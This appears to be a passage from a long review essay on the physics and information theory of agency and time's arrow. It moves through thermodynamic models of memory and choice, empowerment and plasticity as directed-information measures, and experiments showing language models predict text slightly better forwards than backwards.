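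Much of the programme also remains unproved. The main theorem applies only to finite sets. In the MIRI talk, Garrabrant said he expected it to extend to infinite sets with finitely many factors, but not to sets with infinitely many, so it is uncertain whether the framework can describe continuous time. He also listed as an open question whether a computer could always decide, from a list of independences, if one variable must come before another. He listed untangling causal loops as future work, and three years later Garrabrant and colleagues still described using the framework for self-referring systems as speculative.

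## Physical models of an agent: hot and cold systems, sensors and actuators

Garrabrant's framework describes an agent through its variables and leaves out its physical parts. Those parts matter for Ismael's claim that no agent could see effects run backwards, because the claim depends on the energy an agent needs to sense and act. Rovelli built a simple physical model of this to explain memory, then adapted it to action.

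### Balls and pendulums

Rovelli (2020), in *Memory and entropy*, asks why the world contains so many traces of the past that nobody left on purpose. He imagines a closed room in which heavy balls fly about and bounce without losing energy. Pendulums hang from the ceiling, almost at rest, and friction slows any that start to swing. Occasionally a ball hits a pendulum and sets it swinging.

Someone who walks in and sees one pendulum swinging widely can infer that a ball hit it recently. She needs to know only that the balls are fast and that the pendulums usually hang still, which Albert calls their ready state. She has no comparable way to infer which pendulum a ball will hit next. The laws of motion allow the reverse collision, in which a ball takes away nearly all of a swinging pendulum's energy, but this almost never happens.

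The direction comes from a difference in temperature. Rovelli defines each system's temperature T by setting its average energy per independent way of moving equal to ½kT. If the balls and the pendulums had the same temperature, collisions would pass energy in both directions equally often, and a swinging pendulum would not be evidence of a hit. If the balls are hotter, energy usually goes from ball to pendulum.

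According to Rovelli, three conditions are enough to produce traces:

1. The two systems interact so rarely that they don't reach a common temperature during the period in question.
2. One system starts out hotter than the other.
3. The colder system takes a long time to settle down again, so that the trace lasts.

Meteorites and the surface of the moon meet these conditions, and so do walkers and sand. The relevant energy is that of the motion that makes the mark, and a footstep has far more of it than a jiggling grain, even if the walker's skin is cooler than the sand. Rovelli expects that differences in pressure or chemical make-up could play the same role as differences in temperature. The most important imbalance in the universe today is between hydrogen and helium. The early universe expanded and cooled too quickly for them to reach equilibrium, and stars are still turning hydrogen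 into helium, which powers life on Earth.

### The entropy of one trace

When a ball gives a pendulum an amount of energy ΔE, and friction later turns the swing into heat, total entropy rises by about

ΔS = ΔE / Tc − ΔE / Th

where Tc is the temperature of the cold pendulums and Th that of the hot balls. Suppose the balls and pendulums are the size of molecules, with the balls at 600 kelvin and the pendulums at 300, and a ball passes on 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The balls lose 1 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin of entropy and the pendulums gain twice that. The net increase is 1 × 10⁻²³, or slightly more than one bit. With both systems at 300 kelvin, it would be zero.

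Rovelli argues that the information in a trace has to come from somewhere, and that this increase in entropy is the only possible source. For all the traces that the pendulums hold at any one time, he derives the limit

I < C (Th − Tc)² / (k Th Tc) × (1 − e^(−τ/τ′))

C is the heat capacity of the pendulums, τ is how long a swing lasts, and τ′ is how long the balls and pendulums would take to reach a common temperature. One unit of I is about 1.44 bits. The limit is zero if the temperatures are equal or if the swings die out immediately.

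The claim about the only possible source is the weakest step. In Ebtekar and Hutter's toy universe, one system copies another without raising their joint entropy. The copy needs only a memory that starts at a known value, which is a form of low entropy. Rovelli's limit therefore applies to traces that form as they do in his pendulum example, not to every conceivable record. The copy fits better with his broader suggestion in *Memory and Entropy* (Rovelli 2022), the journal version of the paper, that all large-scale information comes from low entropy in the past.

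*Is entropy objective?* (2026) defends the link between traces and rising entropy for processes at a single temperature, which Rovelli's model doesn't cover. It counts the making of the trace, the information this generates and the eventual erasure of that information. By this count, a reversible copy only delays the rise in entropy until someone erases it, though Bennett's work on reversible computing casts doubt on whether even erasure must raise total entropy.

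### Exchanging the roles

A few months later, Rovelli's *Agency in Physics* (2020) reversed the model, making the agent the hot system and the world the cold one. The world consists of N parts with about the same energy. Occasionally the agent passes a little heat to one part, which then has more energy than the rest for a while. The large-scale history up to that moment is the same whichever part receives the heat, but afterwards there are N possible histories. The agent selects one of them, which generates log₂ N bits of information.

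| | Memory | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hotter system | The world | The agent |
| Colder system | The memory | The world |
| Where the trace is | On the memory | On the world |
| Information | A match between the trace and a past event | One possibility out of N |

The entropy accounting is the same as for the pendulums. Selecting one of eight parts takes 3 bits, so an agent at 600 kelvin in a world at 300 kelvin has to pass at least 1.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat to the world. An agent at the same temperature as the world can't select anything.

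By this standard, a hot stone among cold ones is an agent. Rovelli accepts such cases because, for him, calling something an agent means ignoring the physical causes of its behaviour. A gas heats up when something compresses it, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives air down a mountainside, and someone who studies only the gas can treat either as an agent. Applying the do operator to a variable likewise means ignoring its usual causes.

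Rovelli distinguishes several kinds of agent. An *external* agent is anything whose reasons for acting we choose to ignore, such as a meteorite that hits the moon. An *internal* agent, such as a computer that controls a door, has workings that we could reconstruct. An *independent* agent, such as a person, has workings too complex to reconstruct. He intends the model of the hot agent and the cold world for independent agents.

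### The cost of choosing

In *The thermodynamic cost of choosing*, Rovelli (2023) defines a choice as a process whose outcome is unpredictable, and stable once it has happened. This definition excludes a thermostat, because its behaviour is predictable.

Rovelli compares choosing with erasing. Erasing a bit merges two possible histories into one, while choosing splits one history into two. Choosing doesn't lower entropy, even though it does the opposite of erasing, which raises it. Rovelli explains why with a coin toss. A spinning coin doesn't settle on heads or tails until it hits the ground and loses its kinetic energy. Without some such loss, the split would be the first stage of a chance fluctuation and would soon reverse.

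To calculate the cost, he imagines a fast particle in a box with two small windows and a pendulum at each. Which pendulum the particle hits first depends on its exact position and velocity, which nobody knows. The outcome provides one bit of information, so entropy has to rise by at least k ln 2 to make up for it:

ΔE (1/Tc − 1/Th) > k ln 2

The hotter the particle, the less energy it needs to hand over. If it is extremely hot, 1/Th is close to zero and the condition becomes

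ΔE > k Tc ln 2

This equals Landauer's minimum heat for erasing a bit, 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. If the particle were at 600 kelvin, the amount would double. A device that keeps making a choice and then erasing the result raises entropy at both steps.

A human brain uses about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10²¹ choices per second at the minimum energy, so the limit accounts for almost none of the energy people use in thinking. It matters to Rovelli because any limit above zero makes every choice an irreversible process, with a direction in time.

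### Is entropy the only source of direction?

In *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, Rovelli (2022) applies the same reasoning to causation in general. A stone falls into a pond and circular waves spread out. To work out what would have happened without the stone, we could keep the pond's past as it was, in which case the surface stays calm. We could also keep its future as it was, including the spreading waves, and calculate a past in which no stone fell. The laws of motion allow such a past, but the water would have to have been moving in an elaborate way that produced the rings by itself. We reject this history because we know that undisturbed ponds settle down. For Rovelli, that is the only reason the waves count as an effect of the stone and not the reverse.

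Rovelli tests this on two cases without an entropy gradient. If the pond and the stone are in equilibrium, the stone has no more energy than a jiggling water molecule, so its fall makes no detectable difference. If two stones collide without friction, nothing in the collision favours one direction of time. We can say that it changed the earlier velocities into the later ones, or the later into the earlier. Rovelli thinks people say the first because they themselves have a direction in time. They remember what happened before the collision and can affect only what happens after it, and both facts depend on rising entropy.

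So entropy gives causation its direction both through the traces that interventions leave and through the people who think about them. Rovelli (2024) still holds this view in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*. He also suggests that time's arrow might itself depend on perspective, but he calls this idea speculative.

His general proof that causation must get its direction from entropy works by elimination. Its premises are that causation has a direction in time and that the entropy gradient is the only thing in physics that could provide one. Ebtekar and Hutter, who put causation before entropy, would reject the second premise. The two views are closer than this suggests, because *Agency in Physics* includes in the second law both a low-entropy past and the assumption that the exact microstate is otherwise typical, which plays the same role as the fair dice in Ebtekar and Hutter's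 toy universe. But if the proof needs both assumptions, causation may get its direction from the starting condition rather than from the rise of entropy.

### A machine that senses, acts and learns

In Rovelli's models, memory requires something colder than the world, and action requires something hotter. Evans and colleagues describe a machine with a part for each, plus a learning component and a battery.

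The *sensor* stays in a low-energy state until the world does work on it and raises it to a higher one. The *actuator* stays in a high-energy state and drops to a lower one when it does work on the world. Milburn and Shrapnel represent each as a device that jumps at random between two states. If a sensor drops from the upper state at ten times the rate it rises from the lower one, it will be in the lower state, ready for use, 91 per cent of the time. An actuator's rates are reversed, so it is usually in the upper state. The battery keeps both devices out of equilibrium with their surroundings and resets them after use, which gives off heat.

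The learning component records each action and predicts the sensor's next reading. It then compares the prediction with the actual reading and uses the error to adjust its settings.

For example, suppose the machine fires particles at a small hill. Slow particles roll back to it, and fast ones go over the top and don't return. At first it fires both kinds equally often. Whenever a particle fails to return, the machine cuts its chance of firing a fast one by a tenth. That chance drops from 50 per cent to 17 per cent after ten losses, and to 2 per cent after thirty. The machine's settings now reflect the fact that slow particles come back, though it contains no representation of the hill. In Milburn and Shrapnel's view, a causal relation is a set of internal settings like this.

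Learning gives off heat too. A machine learning to sort pictures of sheep from pictures of goats might be right half the time before training, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether each answer is correct. Once it is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the uncertainty is 0.08 bits. The entropy of its surroundings has to rise to compensate, and it does so because each adjustment turns some work into heat. The machine also needs noise to learn. Cooling it reduces the noise but slows the learning, and without quantum effects, learning would stop at absolute zero.

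Evans and colleagues argue that the machine's distinction between what it senses and what it does has to line up with the entropy gradient. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A sensor reading is informative only if the sensor was ready and the world then pushed it out of that state. Getting it ready gives off heat, so this sequence runs in the direction of rising entropy. The events that the sensor registers lie on the low-entropy side of the reading.
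2. The actuator first takes energy from the battery and then releases it into the world. The results of an action therefore lie on the high-entropy side.
3. The learning component corrects its predictions by giving off heat, so it can learn only how sensor readings follow from actions.
4. The machine's model of the world therefore treats its actions as things it can set and its readings as things that respond. It has knowledge of one side of time and influence over the other.

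Milburn and Shrapnel point out that reversing time turns a sensor into an actuator. They argue that this happens because the rates of jumping up and down swap, but a device that jumps between two states at fixed rates looks the same in both directions of time. The reversal instead affects what happens when something triggers the device. If a film shows the world pushing a sensor into its upper state, the same film played backwards shows a device dropping to its lower state and pushing on the world. Evans and colleagues accept that entropy might rise in opposite directions in time in different parts of the universe, and that agents in those parts would then disagree about which events are causes.

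Not every sensor fits this description. A Geiger counter is held at a high voltage, and the particle it detects only triggers a discharge, so the direction of energy flow does not distinguish sensing from acting in general. The argument still holds, because a Geiger counter also needs a power supply to get it ready. Bennett's point about resetting is a more serious objection to the argument. The conclusion is safest for machines that work amid noise and at a reasonable speed, which include all known animals and robots.

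For those machines, the model supports Ismael's view. An agent's hardware determines which variables it can learn about, so a machine with only a lamp and a light detector could not learn about sound. But different hardware would not let the machine learn the relations in reverse while it relied on the same entropy gradient.

### Does a choice have to be random?

By Rovelli's definition, a chess computer doesn't make a choice, because its rules and the position on the board determine its move. In *Agency in Physics*, he says such a decision produces no entropy. Ebtekar and Hutter don't think decisions need to be random. They treat a decision as the output of an algorithm that estimates the results of many possible actions.

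Suppose a woman hears a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella, and anyone who knew the forecast and her habits could have predicted that she would. Only one action was possible, so Rovelli's minimum entropy increase is zero, because log₂ 1 is zero. The information in her action came from the forecast. Taking the umbrella still affects only what happens later, so the entropy increase required for an unpredictable choice can't explain why her action influences only the future.

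Rovelli could answer that the agent relies on traces of the past and leaves new ones, and that both kinds of trace depend on the entropy gradient whether or not her decision is predictable. He also agrees that brains work out the likely results of different actions. The answer is good, but it means that his theory of traces explains the direction of most deliberate actions, and the thermodynamic requirements of choosing add little to that explanation.

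It is also unclear to whom the outcome must be unpredictable. *Agency in Physics* treats a process too complex to reconstruct the same way as one decided by microscopic fluctuations. But a computer can scramble a secret number by fixed rules and produce results that look random to anyone who doesn't know the number. The heat the computer gives off doesn't depend on who knows it. Rovelli's minimum therefore makes sense only when microscopic details settle the outcome, as with the particle and the two pendulums.

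### When forgetting saves energy

Landauer's limit also works in reverse. Letting a bit in a known state become random can turn up to kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings into useful work. Physicists have studied hypothetical agents that extract work this way by reading a tape of bits and rewriting each one. If the bits alternate between 0 and 1, an agent that remembers the last bit knows the next one, and at 300 kelvin it can gain up to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules from each, while an agent without a memory finds 0 and 1 equally often and gains nothing. The most efficient agents in these tape models are those that predict well.

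An agent that writes on a tape doesn't affect what it reads next, whereas real agents change what they later observe. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the tape with an environment that receives each action and sends back an observation. It defines the environment's *work capacity* as the highest average rate at which any agent could extract work from it. In this setting, agents that predict as well as possible are generally inefficient, even if they have only a small memory. An efficient agent has to balance predicting and forgetting.

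Landauer's limit shows why. If all bits have the same energy, the work an agent gains per round, averaged over a long time, is at most

kT ln 2 × [H(action | memory) − H(observation | memory)]

where "memory" means what the agent has stored after acting and before the observation arrives. Predicting the observation makes the second term smaller, which helps. Remembering the action makes the first term smaller, which hurts. On a tape, the agent can forget what it wrote and predict just as well, but in an environment that responds to actions, a good prediction may depend on remembering them.

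If an environment sends back the agent's own bit but flips it one time in five, the agent has to remember the bit it sent in order to predict as well as possible. The first term is then zero and the second is 0.72 bits, so at 300 kelvin the agent *uses* at least 2.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules per round. An agent that keeps no record and sends each bit back unchanged uses no energy.

Fiderer and colleagues assume that later inputs can't affect earlier outputs, so their result concerns how much energy agents need to remember and act, not why they remember the past and influence the future. The energy savings are far too small to matter for today's computers, but they might matter inside cells. Fiderer and colleagues cite evidence that ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, use less than about ten times Landauer's minimum energy for simple decoding steps.

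## An agent as a two-way channel: measuring what it takes in and what it can change

Information theory can measure in bits how much the world affects an agent through its sensors and how much the agent affects the world through its actuators, whatever the agent is made of. This approach reduces the agent and its world to a sequence of actions and observations, A₁, O₁, A₂, O₂ and so on, in the order they happen.

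### Information with a direction

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times. A parrot always calls "heads" before the first toss, and before each later toss it repeats the previous result. The ten calls and the ten tosses have 9 bits of mutual information, because the calls reveal every toss but the last. Mutual information is symmetric, so this figure does not show whether the coin influences the parrot or the parrot influences the coin.

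*Directed information* separates these cases by respecting the order of events. The information theorist James Massey introduced it in 1990, building on the work of Hans Marko, who had used similar quantities to study how two monkeys interacted. From actions to observations, it is

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ : Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the amount that the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already revealed. The parrot's calls only repeat earlier tosses, so every term is zero. In the other direction, the formula is

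I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁ : Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

which gives 9 bits for the parrot. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, use an equivalent example.

The two directions always add up to the mutual information, a result known as Massey's conservation law. The entropy of the whole exchange can be written as a sum, with one term for the uncertainty about each symbol given everything before it. The entropies of the actions alone and the observations alone can be expanded the same way. Mutual information is H(A) + H(O) − H(A,O), and subtracting term by term leaves the two sums above.

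Directed information is also related to Pearl's interventions. We learn how nine of the tosses came out by hearing the parrot's calls, but we would learn nothing about them if we forced the parrot to make the same calls. Tsur and colleagues explain that the average gap between observing a sequence of actions and setting it equals I(O → A), which is 9 bits here.

This holds only if the causal graph follows the order of time and includes all common causes. Suppose a woman hears a forecast, takes an umbrella, and then it rains. If the recorded observations include the forecast, her umbrella provides no further information about the rain. If the observations omit it, the directed information from umbrella to rain is above zero, even though the umbrella has no effect on the rain.

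### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) measures an agent's control over its future by the capacity of the channel from its actions to its later observations. This capacity is the most information the agent could send through the channel if it chose its actions in the best way for doing so.

For example, an agent sets a switch to on or off at each step and then sees whether a lamp is lit. The wiring is faulty, and 10 per cent of the time the lamp does the opposite of what it should. If the agent uses both settings equally often, the lamp's entropy is 1 bit. Someone who knows the setting still has an uncertainty of

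0.1 log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

about the lamp, so the setting provides 0.53 bits. No other way of choosing does better, which makes the agent's empowerment 0.53 bits per step.

An agent that chose "on" 90 per cent of the time would send only 0.21 bits, but its empowerment would still be 0.53 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) stresses that the best way of choosing is used only to score a situation, not to predict what anyone will do. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) notes that the score also depends on which results we count. The same switch gives no empowerment if we count only the temperature outside.

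Klyubin and his co-authors considered only sequences of actions fixed in advance. In 2011 Philippe Capdepuy extended the definition to agents that react along the way, by replacing mutual information with directed information.

### Plasticity

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) adds *plasticity* as a measure for the other direction. An agent's plasticity is the directed information from its observations to its actions. We can calculate it for one environment or take its maximum over a set of environments.

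Plasticity is zero for an agent that always does the same thing, follows a clock or responds only to its own past actions. It is also zero for Price's imaginary spectator, which remembers everything but never acts on it. Plasticity therefore measures how much an agent uses its records, not whether it has them. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring how observations affect an agent's internal state instead, which would come closer to measuring memory.

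Now the agent copies the lamp, setting the switch to on after seeing the lamp lit and to off after seeing it dark, but it makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time. If a coin toss controlled the lamp, the same calculation as before would give the agent a plasticity of 0.53 bits per step, the highest that any environment allows this agent.

When the faulty switch controls the lamp, the plasticity is lower. Each setting then differs from the previous one only if either the wiring or the agent goes wrong, but not both, which happens 18 per cent of the time. Someone who knows the earlier settings is therefore uncertain about the next one by only 0.68 bits. Seeing the lamp reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the observation contributes 0.21 bits. These are the actual amounts, in bits per step after the first:

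| How the agent sets the switch | What controls the lamp | Actions to observations | Observations to actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| By tossing a coin | The faulty switch | 0.53 | 0 |
| By copying the lamp, with mistakes | A separate coin toss | 0 | 0.53 |
| By copying the lamp, with mistakes | The faulty switch | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| By copying the lamp perfectly | A perfect switch | 0 | 0 |

In the last case nothing changes after the first step, so neither side can tell the other anything new.

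Massey's definition covers only complete histories. To measure how Monday's actions affect Friday's observations, Abel and colleagues extend it to any two periods. For actions from step a to step b and observations from step c to step d, their *generalised directed information* is

Σ I(Aₐ…Aₘ : Oᵢ | A₁…Aₐ₋₁, O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Here i runs from the later of a and c up to d, and m is the earlier of b and i. Taking the actions before step a as known prevents an earlier common cause from counting as influence. If all the actions come after the observations, the sum has no terms, so the result is zero by definition, regardless of the data.

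### The mirror result

An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. Abel and colleagues prove this by treating the agent and the environment alike. An agent is a function from the history to the probabilities of the next action, and an environment is a function from the history to the probabilities of the next observation. Swapping "action" and "observation" turns each definition into the other. Whatever flows into the agent flows out of the environment, so the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment are the same quantity. For example, if Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment.

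The result follows almost immediately from the definitions, but it creates a problem for another of their suggestions, that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. Whenever an agent passes this test, its environment passes too. The lamp and its faulty wiring would be as much an agent as whoever copies the lamp. The test may state a necessary condition for agency, but we can't use it to identify which side is the agent.

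Plasticity can also be zero when the environment is predictable. Suppose a woman plays chess against a program that always answers the same moves in the same way. Her moves determine the program's replies, so the replies provide no further information, and her plasticity is zero even if she studies each one carefully. Abel and colleagues accept this result because such an environment could not have behaved differently. They add that a version of plasticity based on the agent's limited memory would avoid it.

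The mirror result implies that the program's actual empowerment is also zero, even though its replies may decide the game. Rovelli's account of choice has the same difficulty with chess computers because, like actual empowerment, it counts behaviour as making a difference only if the past does not determine that behaviour.

### Why the two quantities limit each other

By the conservation law, the actual plasticity and empowerment over the same two periods add up to the mutual information between the actions and the observations, given what came before. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence, and a sequence of n symbols, each with k possible values, has an entropy of at most n log₂ k bits. So with one-bit actions and observations, plasticity and empowerment can't add up to more than 1 bit per step.

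The formula in Abel and colleagues' paper counts one symbol too few in each period, so it gives a limit of zero for a single step, even though one use of the faulty switch can send 0.53 bits. Counting every symbol corrects this without affecting the rest of the proof.

The switch and the copying agent can each reach at most 0.53 bits, which adds up to 1.06 bits. This doesn't break the limit, because the switch reaches its maximum only with an agent that tosses a coin, and the copying agent reaches its maximum only with a random lamp. The switch and the copying agent together reach 0.42 bits.

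Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At the left end the light is random and the lever does nothing, while at the right end the lever controls the light completely. The further right the mouse goes, the more it controls the light and the less it can learn from it.

But the theorem limits only the sum. Replacing the perfect switch and perfect copying in the table with faulty versions raises both quantities. Raising one forces the other down only when the sum is close to its limit. An agent can also learn in one period and act in another, since the limit applies separately to each pair of periods.

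### Maximising plasticity

In reinforcement learning, a Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever situation comes next. Researchers already had such equations for empowerment, and Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, derive one for plasticity:

V(s, a) = max E[log₂ (π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a)) + γV(s′, a′)]

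The agent took action a in state s, is now in state s′, and is about to take action a′. Its policy π gives the probability of a′ in each state, and q is the average of that probability over all the states that might have followed. The logarithm is large when the agent does something in s′ that it would rarely have done in the other possible states. Its average is the information that the new state provides about the next action. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

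Lucas and Precup prove that repeatedly updating V by this equation converges to a unique solution, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If γ is 0.9, fifty rounds reduce that error to at most about half a per cent of its initial size. They also prove that the agent never needs to act at random. The quantity to maximise is convex in the policy's probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at an extreme point, where each probability is 0 or 1.

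In a test with two states and two actions, the best policy had a plasticity of about 0.92 bits, out of a possible 1, and no empowerment. It had no empowerment because the agent was predictable, like the chess program. In a larger test, the agent chose a room where every move took it to a random place over one where it could move freely. Maximising plasticity alone therefore makes an agent seek out noise, whether or not there is anything to learn from it. Lucas and Precup see the equation as a step towards agents that balance plasticity, empowerment and ordinary rewards.

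The equation differs slightly from the original definition because it treats only the previous state and action as known, whereas directed information accounts for the whole history of actions. Policies with the same value in the equation can therefore differ in total plasticity.

### Predicting by finding out and predicting by overwriting

Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft, considers deterministic worlds that seem random only because the agent doesn't know the initial conditions. The agent senses and acts through a limited interface, such as a camera and a gripper. If everything that connects its actions with its observations passes through an interface with a total capacity of b bits, then

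I(A → O) + I(O → A) ≤ b

If a robot's link to the outside world can carry 1,000 bits and 700 of them go to influencing what it observes, at most 300 are left for observations to influence what it does.

Csaky also shows that an agent can predict an outcome perfectly either by learning the hidden facts that determine it or by forcing the outcome regardless of those facts. Wiping a flash drive, for example, makes its contents predictable even to someone who has never read them.

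In one of Csaky's examples, an agent can either inspect a hidden 4-bit number or set an unrelated 8-bit display. An agent that maximises empowerment sets the display, because the display offers more possible results. It then has only a one in sixteen chance of guessing the hidden number. In another example, an agent that cares only about predicting a final value can set the value to zero instead of investigating. These examples show that an agent can have a great deal of influence without any knowledge of the matter at hand, or complete knowledge of it without any influence. Csaky designed them to produce failures, so they don't show how common such failures are.

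### What happens if we reverse the order?

If we reverse the order of events in the example of the agent that sets the faulty switch by tossing a coin, each state of the lamp comes before the switch setting, and the two still match 90 per cent of the time. The probabilities are the same as if the lamp lit up at random and the agent copied it, with mistakes 10 per cent of the time. The agent's 0.53 bits of empowerment therefore become 0.53 bits of plasticity.

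So the formulas give a direction only because someone has already ordered the events. Garrabrant's method of inferring order from independence doesn't help, because with evenly balanced bits it would put each before the other.

The definitions also assume that the agent and its environment are separate and affect each other only through the listed actions and observations. But an embedded agent is connected to its surroundings in many other ways, such as through the forecast that links the umbrella to the rain. To calculate empowerment, we also have to vary the agent's actions freely, which raises Demski and Garrabrant's question of what it means to set an action that has causes of its own. Empowerment and plasticity can therefore describe the asymmetry between records and influence in bits, but they can't explain it.

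### Putting the agent back into the world

An embedded version would have to draw the boundary in the physical state of the world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) does this by treating the agent as a finite region of a larger computation, such as the Game of Life. The next state of a 10 × 10 block of cells depends on the block and the 44 cells around it. The block's state two steps ahead depends on the block and the nearest 96 cells outside it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the surroundings affect such a region only through its input cells, the region behaves like an ordinary agent that receives observations and produces actions.

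The region's size limits its memory, so a block of 100 cells can store at most 100 bits. Lewandowski and colleagues measure an agent's ability to adapt by how much its past behaviour shortens the shortest program that reproduces its future behaviour. They prove that this quantity is also limited, because the agent must use the same capacity to produce complex behaviour and to make that behaviour predictable. But the Game of Life has a built-in direction of time. Each board determines the next one, but different boards can lead to the same next board, so the current board does not always determine the previous one.

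In one version of Csaky's model, the agent and its environment divide a fixed number of bits between them. If an agent has 100 bits in a world of 1,000, it can identify at most 100 bits of hidden information. To set the other 900 bits to chosen values, whatever they were before, it needs at least 900 one-bit actions.

Reversible laws would impose a stricter limit. If the agent set the 900 bits to zero, their old contents would have to go somewhere else, and an agent with 100 blank bits has room for only 100 of them. Copying something into memory also uses up blank bits, so in a closed, reversible world, recording and overwriting would compete for the same supply. They would also compete for energy, which *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accounts for by measuring empowerment per joule.

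Unlike the Game of Life, Ebtekar and Hutter's toy universe has reversible laws. If we calculated empowerment and plasticity for a system inside it, the order of events would follow from the universe's starting condition instead of being assumed. We would still need to justify the boundary around the system, since Ebtekar and Hutter also divide their universe into systems in advance.

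## Language models trained forwards and backwards: does a passive predictor find a direction

Directed information gives a direction only because someone has already ordered the events. A learner that never acts might still be sensitive to that order if a sequence were easier to predict from one end than from the other. This is easy to test with language models, which can be trained to predict text from the end to the beginning.

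A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

### Why both directions should be equally hard

By the chain rule of probability, we can break up the probability of a three-token text from either end:

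P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b)

P(a, b, c) = P(c) × P(b | c) × P(a | b, c)

Taking −ln turns each product into a sum of losses. A model that knew the true probabilities would therefore have the same total loss in both directions, although the losses on particular tokens could differ. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the 81 products of two one-digit numbers. For the line 3 × 4 = 12, a perfect model has these losses, in nats:

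| Reading order | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | 4.39 |
| Backwards | 0 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.91 | 4.39 |

Reading 3 × 4 = 12 forwards, the model can't predict the two factors, but they determine the product. Reading backwards, it starts with the final 2. Since 12 of the 81 products end in 2, the loss on that digit is ln(81/12), or 1.91. Once the model has read everything except the first factor, that factor can only be 3.

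The equality holds only for perfect models. A real model's average loss is the entropy of the text plus a penalty for getting the probabilities wrong, and that penalty can depend on the direction. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text or the previous one. He noted that guessing backwards seemed much harder to them, but their scores were "only slightly poorer".

### The forward advantage

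Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in direction. Both models in a pair had the same design and settings and received the same batches of text, but one received each batch with its tokens in reverse order. The text came from CC-100, a large collection of filtered web pages, and most of the models used the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. With up to 256 tokens visible at a time, the backward models' losses compared with the forward ones' as follows:

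| Parameters (millions) | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 13.7 | +0.10% | +0.63% |
| 22 | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 55.6 | +0.26% | +1.64% |
| 162 | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 | +0.76% | +2.65% |

The largest English models had losses of 2.880 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards, so the forward model typically gave the correct token about 2 per cent more probability. For French, the figure was about 8 per cent.

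The forward model also did better in nine other languages, including Arabic and Hebrew. Their scripts run from right to left, but the forward model still processes the words in the order people say them. In Vietnamese, the gap was 1.67 per cent for models with 405 million parameters and 2.81 per cent for models with 1.6 billion.

In English and French, the gap also grew as the context window lengthened from 16 to 512 tokens. A model given only two tokens at a time just has to learn how often each pair occurs, which is equally easy in both directions. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore think the gap comes from connections across long stretches of text.

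The gap in Greek was 2.46 per cent, plus or minus 0.18, over four runs, which is too consistent to be chance. The forward models still did better when the team built the token vocabulary from reversed text, so the way the text is split into tokens doesn't explain the gap either. Older types of network also did better forwards once they were large enough, though by less than 1 per cent.

### Multiplying and factoring

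Papadopoulos and colleagues explain the gap by pointing out that a calculation can be easy in one direction and hard in the other even if it loses no information. They trained models on 100 million lines, each containing two prime numbers below 100,000, the smaller one first, followed by their product. The primes and their product determine each other, so the lowest possible total loss is 17.6 nats in either direction.

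| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, perfect model | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Forwards, trained model | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Backwards, perfect model | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.6 |
| Backwards, trained model | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

The forward model partly learned to multiply. The backward model had to factor, and it learned less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product. Given the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly, which only takes division. An ordinary program can factor numbers this small immediately by trial and error, so the difficulty depends on the learner as well as the data.

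Web pages contain little factoring, so Papadopoulos and colleagues also describe a more general mechanism. They consider artificial languages in which each line is a string of random bits followed by a second string calculated from it. They call the rule *sparse* if each new bit depends on only a few old ones, and point out that the inverse of a sparse rule is usually less sparse. Suppose each string has 20 bits. The first new bit copies the first old bit, and each later one shows whether the old bit in its position differs from the one before it. Each new bit depends on at most two old ones, but working out the last old bit requires all 20 new ones.

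In their experiments, models learned sparser rules more easily. The team also changed a few entries in a rule that a forward and a backward model had already learned. After six changes and 400 more training steps, the forward model's loss was 0.367 and the backward model's was 0.387. With two changes, the difference was within the margin of error.

This could explain the gap, but not why it favours reading forwards. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that people can teach each other new ways of speaking only if the changes are simple for someone who hears the words in order. Languages would then gradually become easier to predict forwards. This seems plausible, but experiments with strings of bits can't show that languages developed this way. If they did, the direction comes from how people speak and listen, not from the events they talk about.

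### Reversed and shuffled neuroscience

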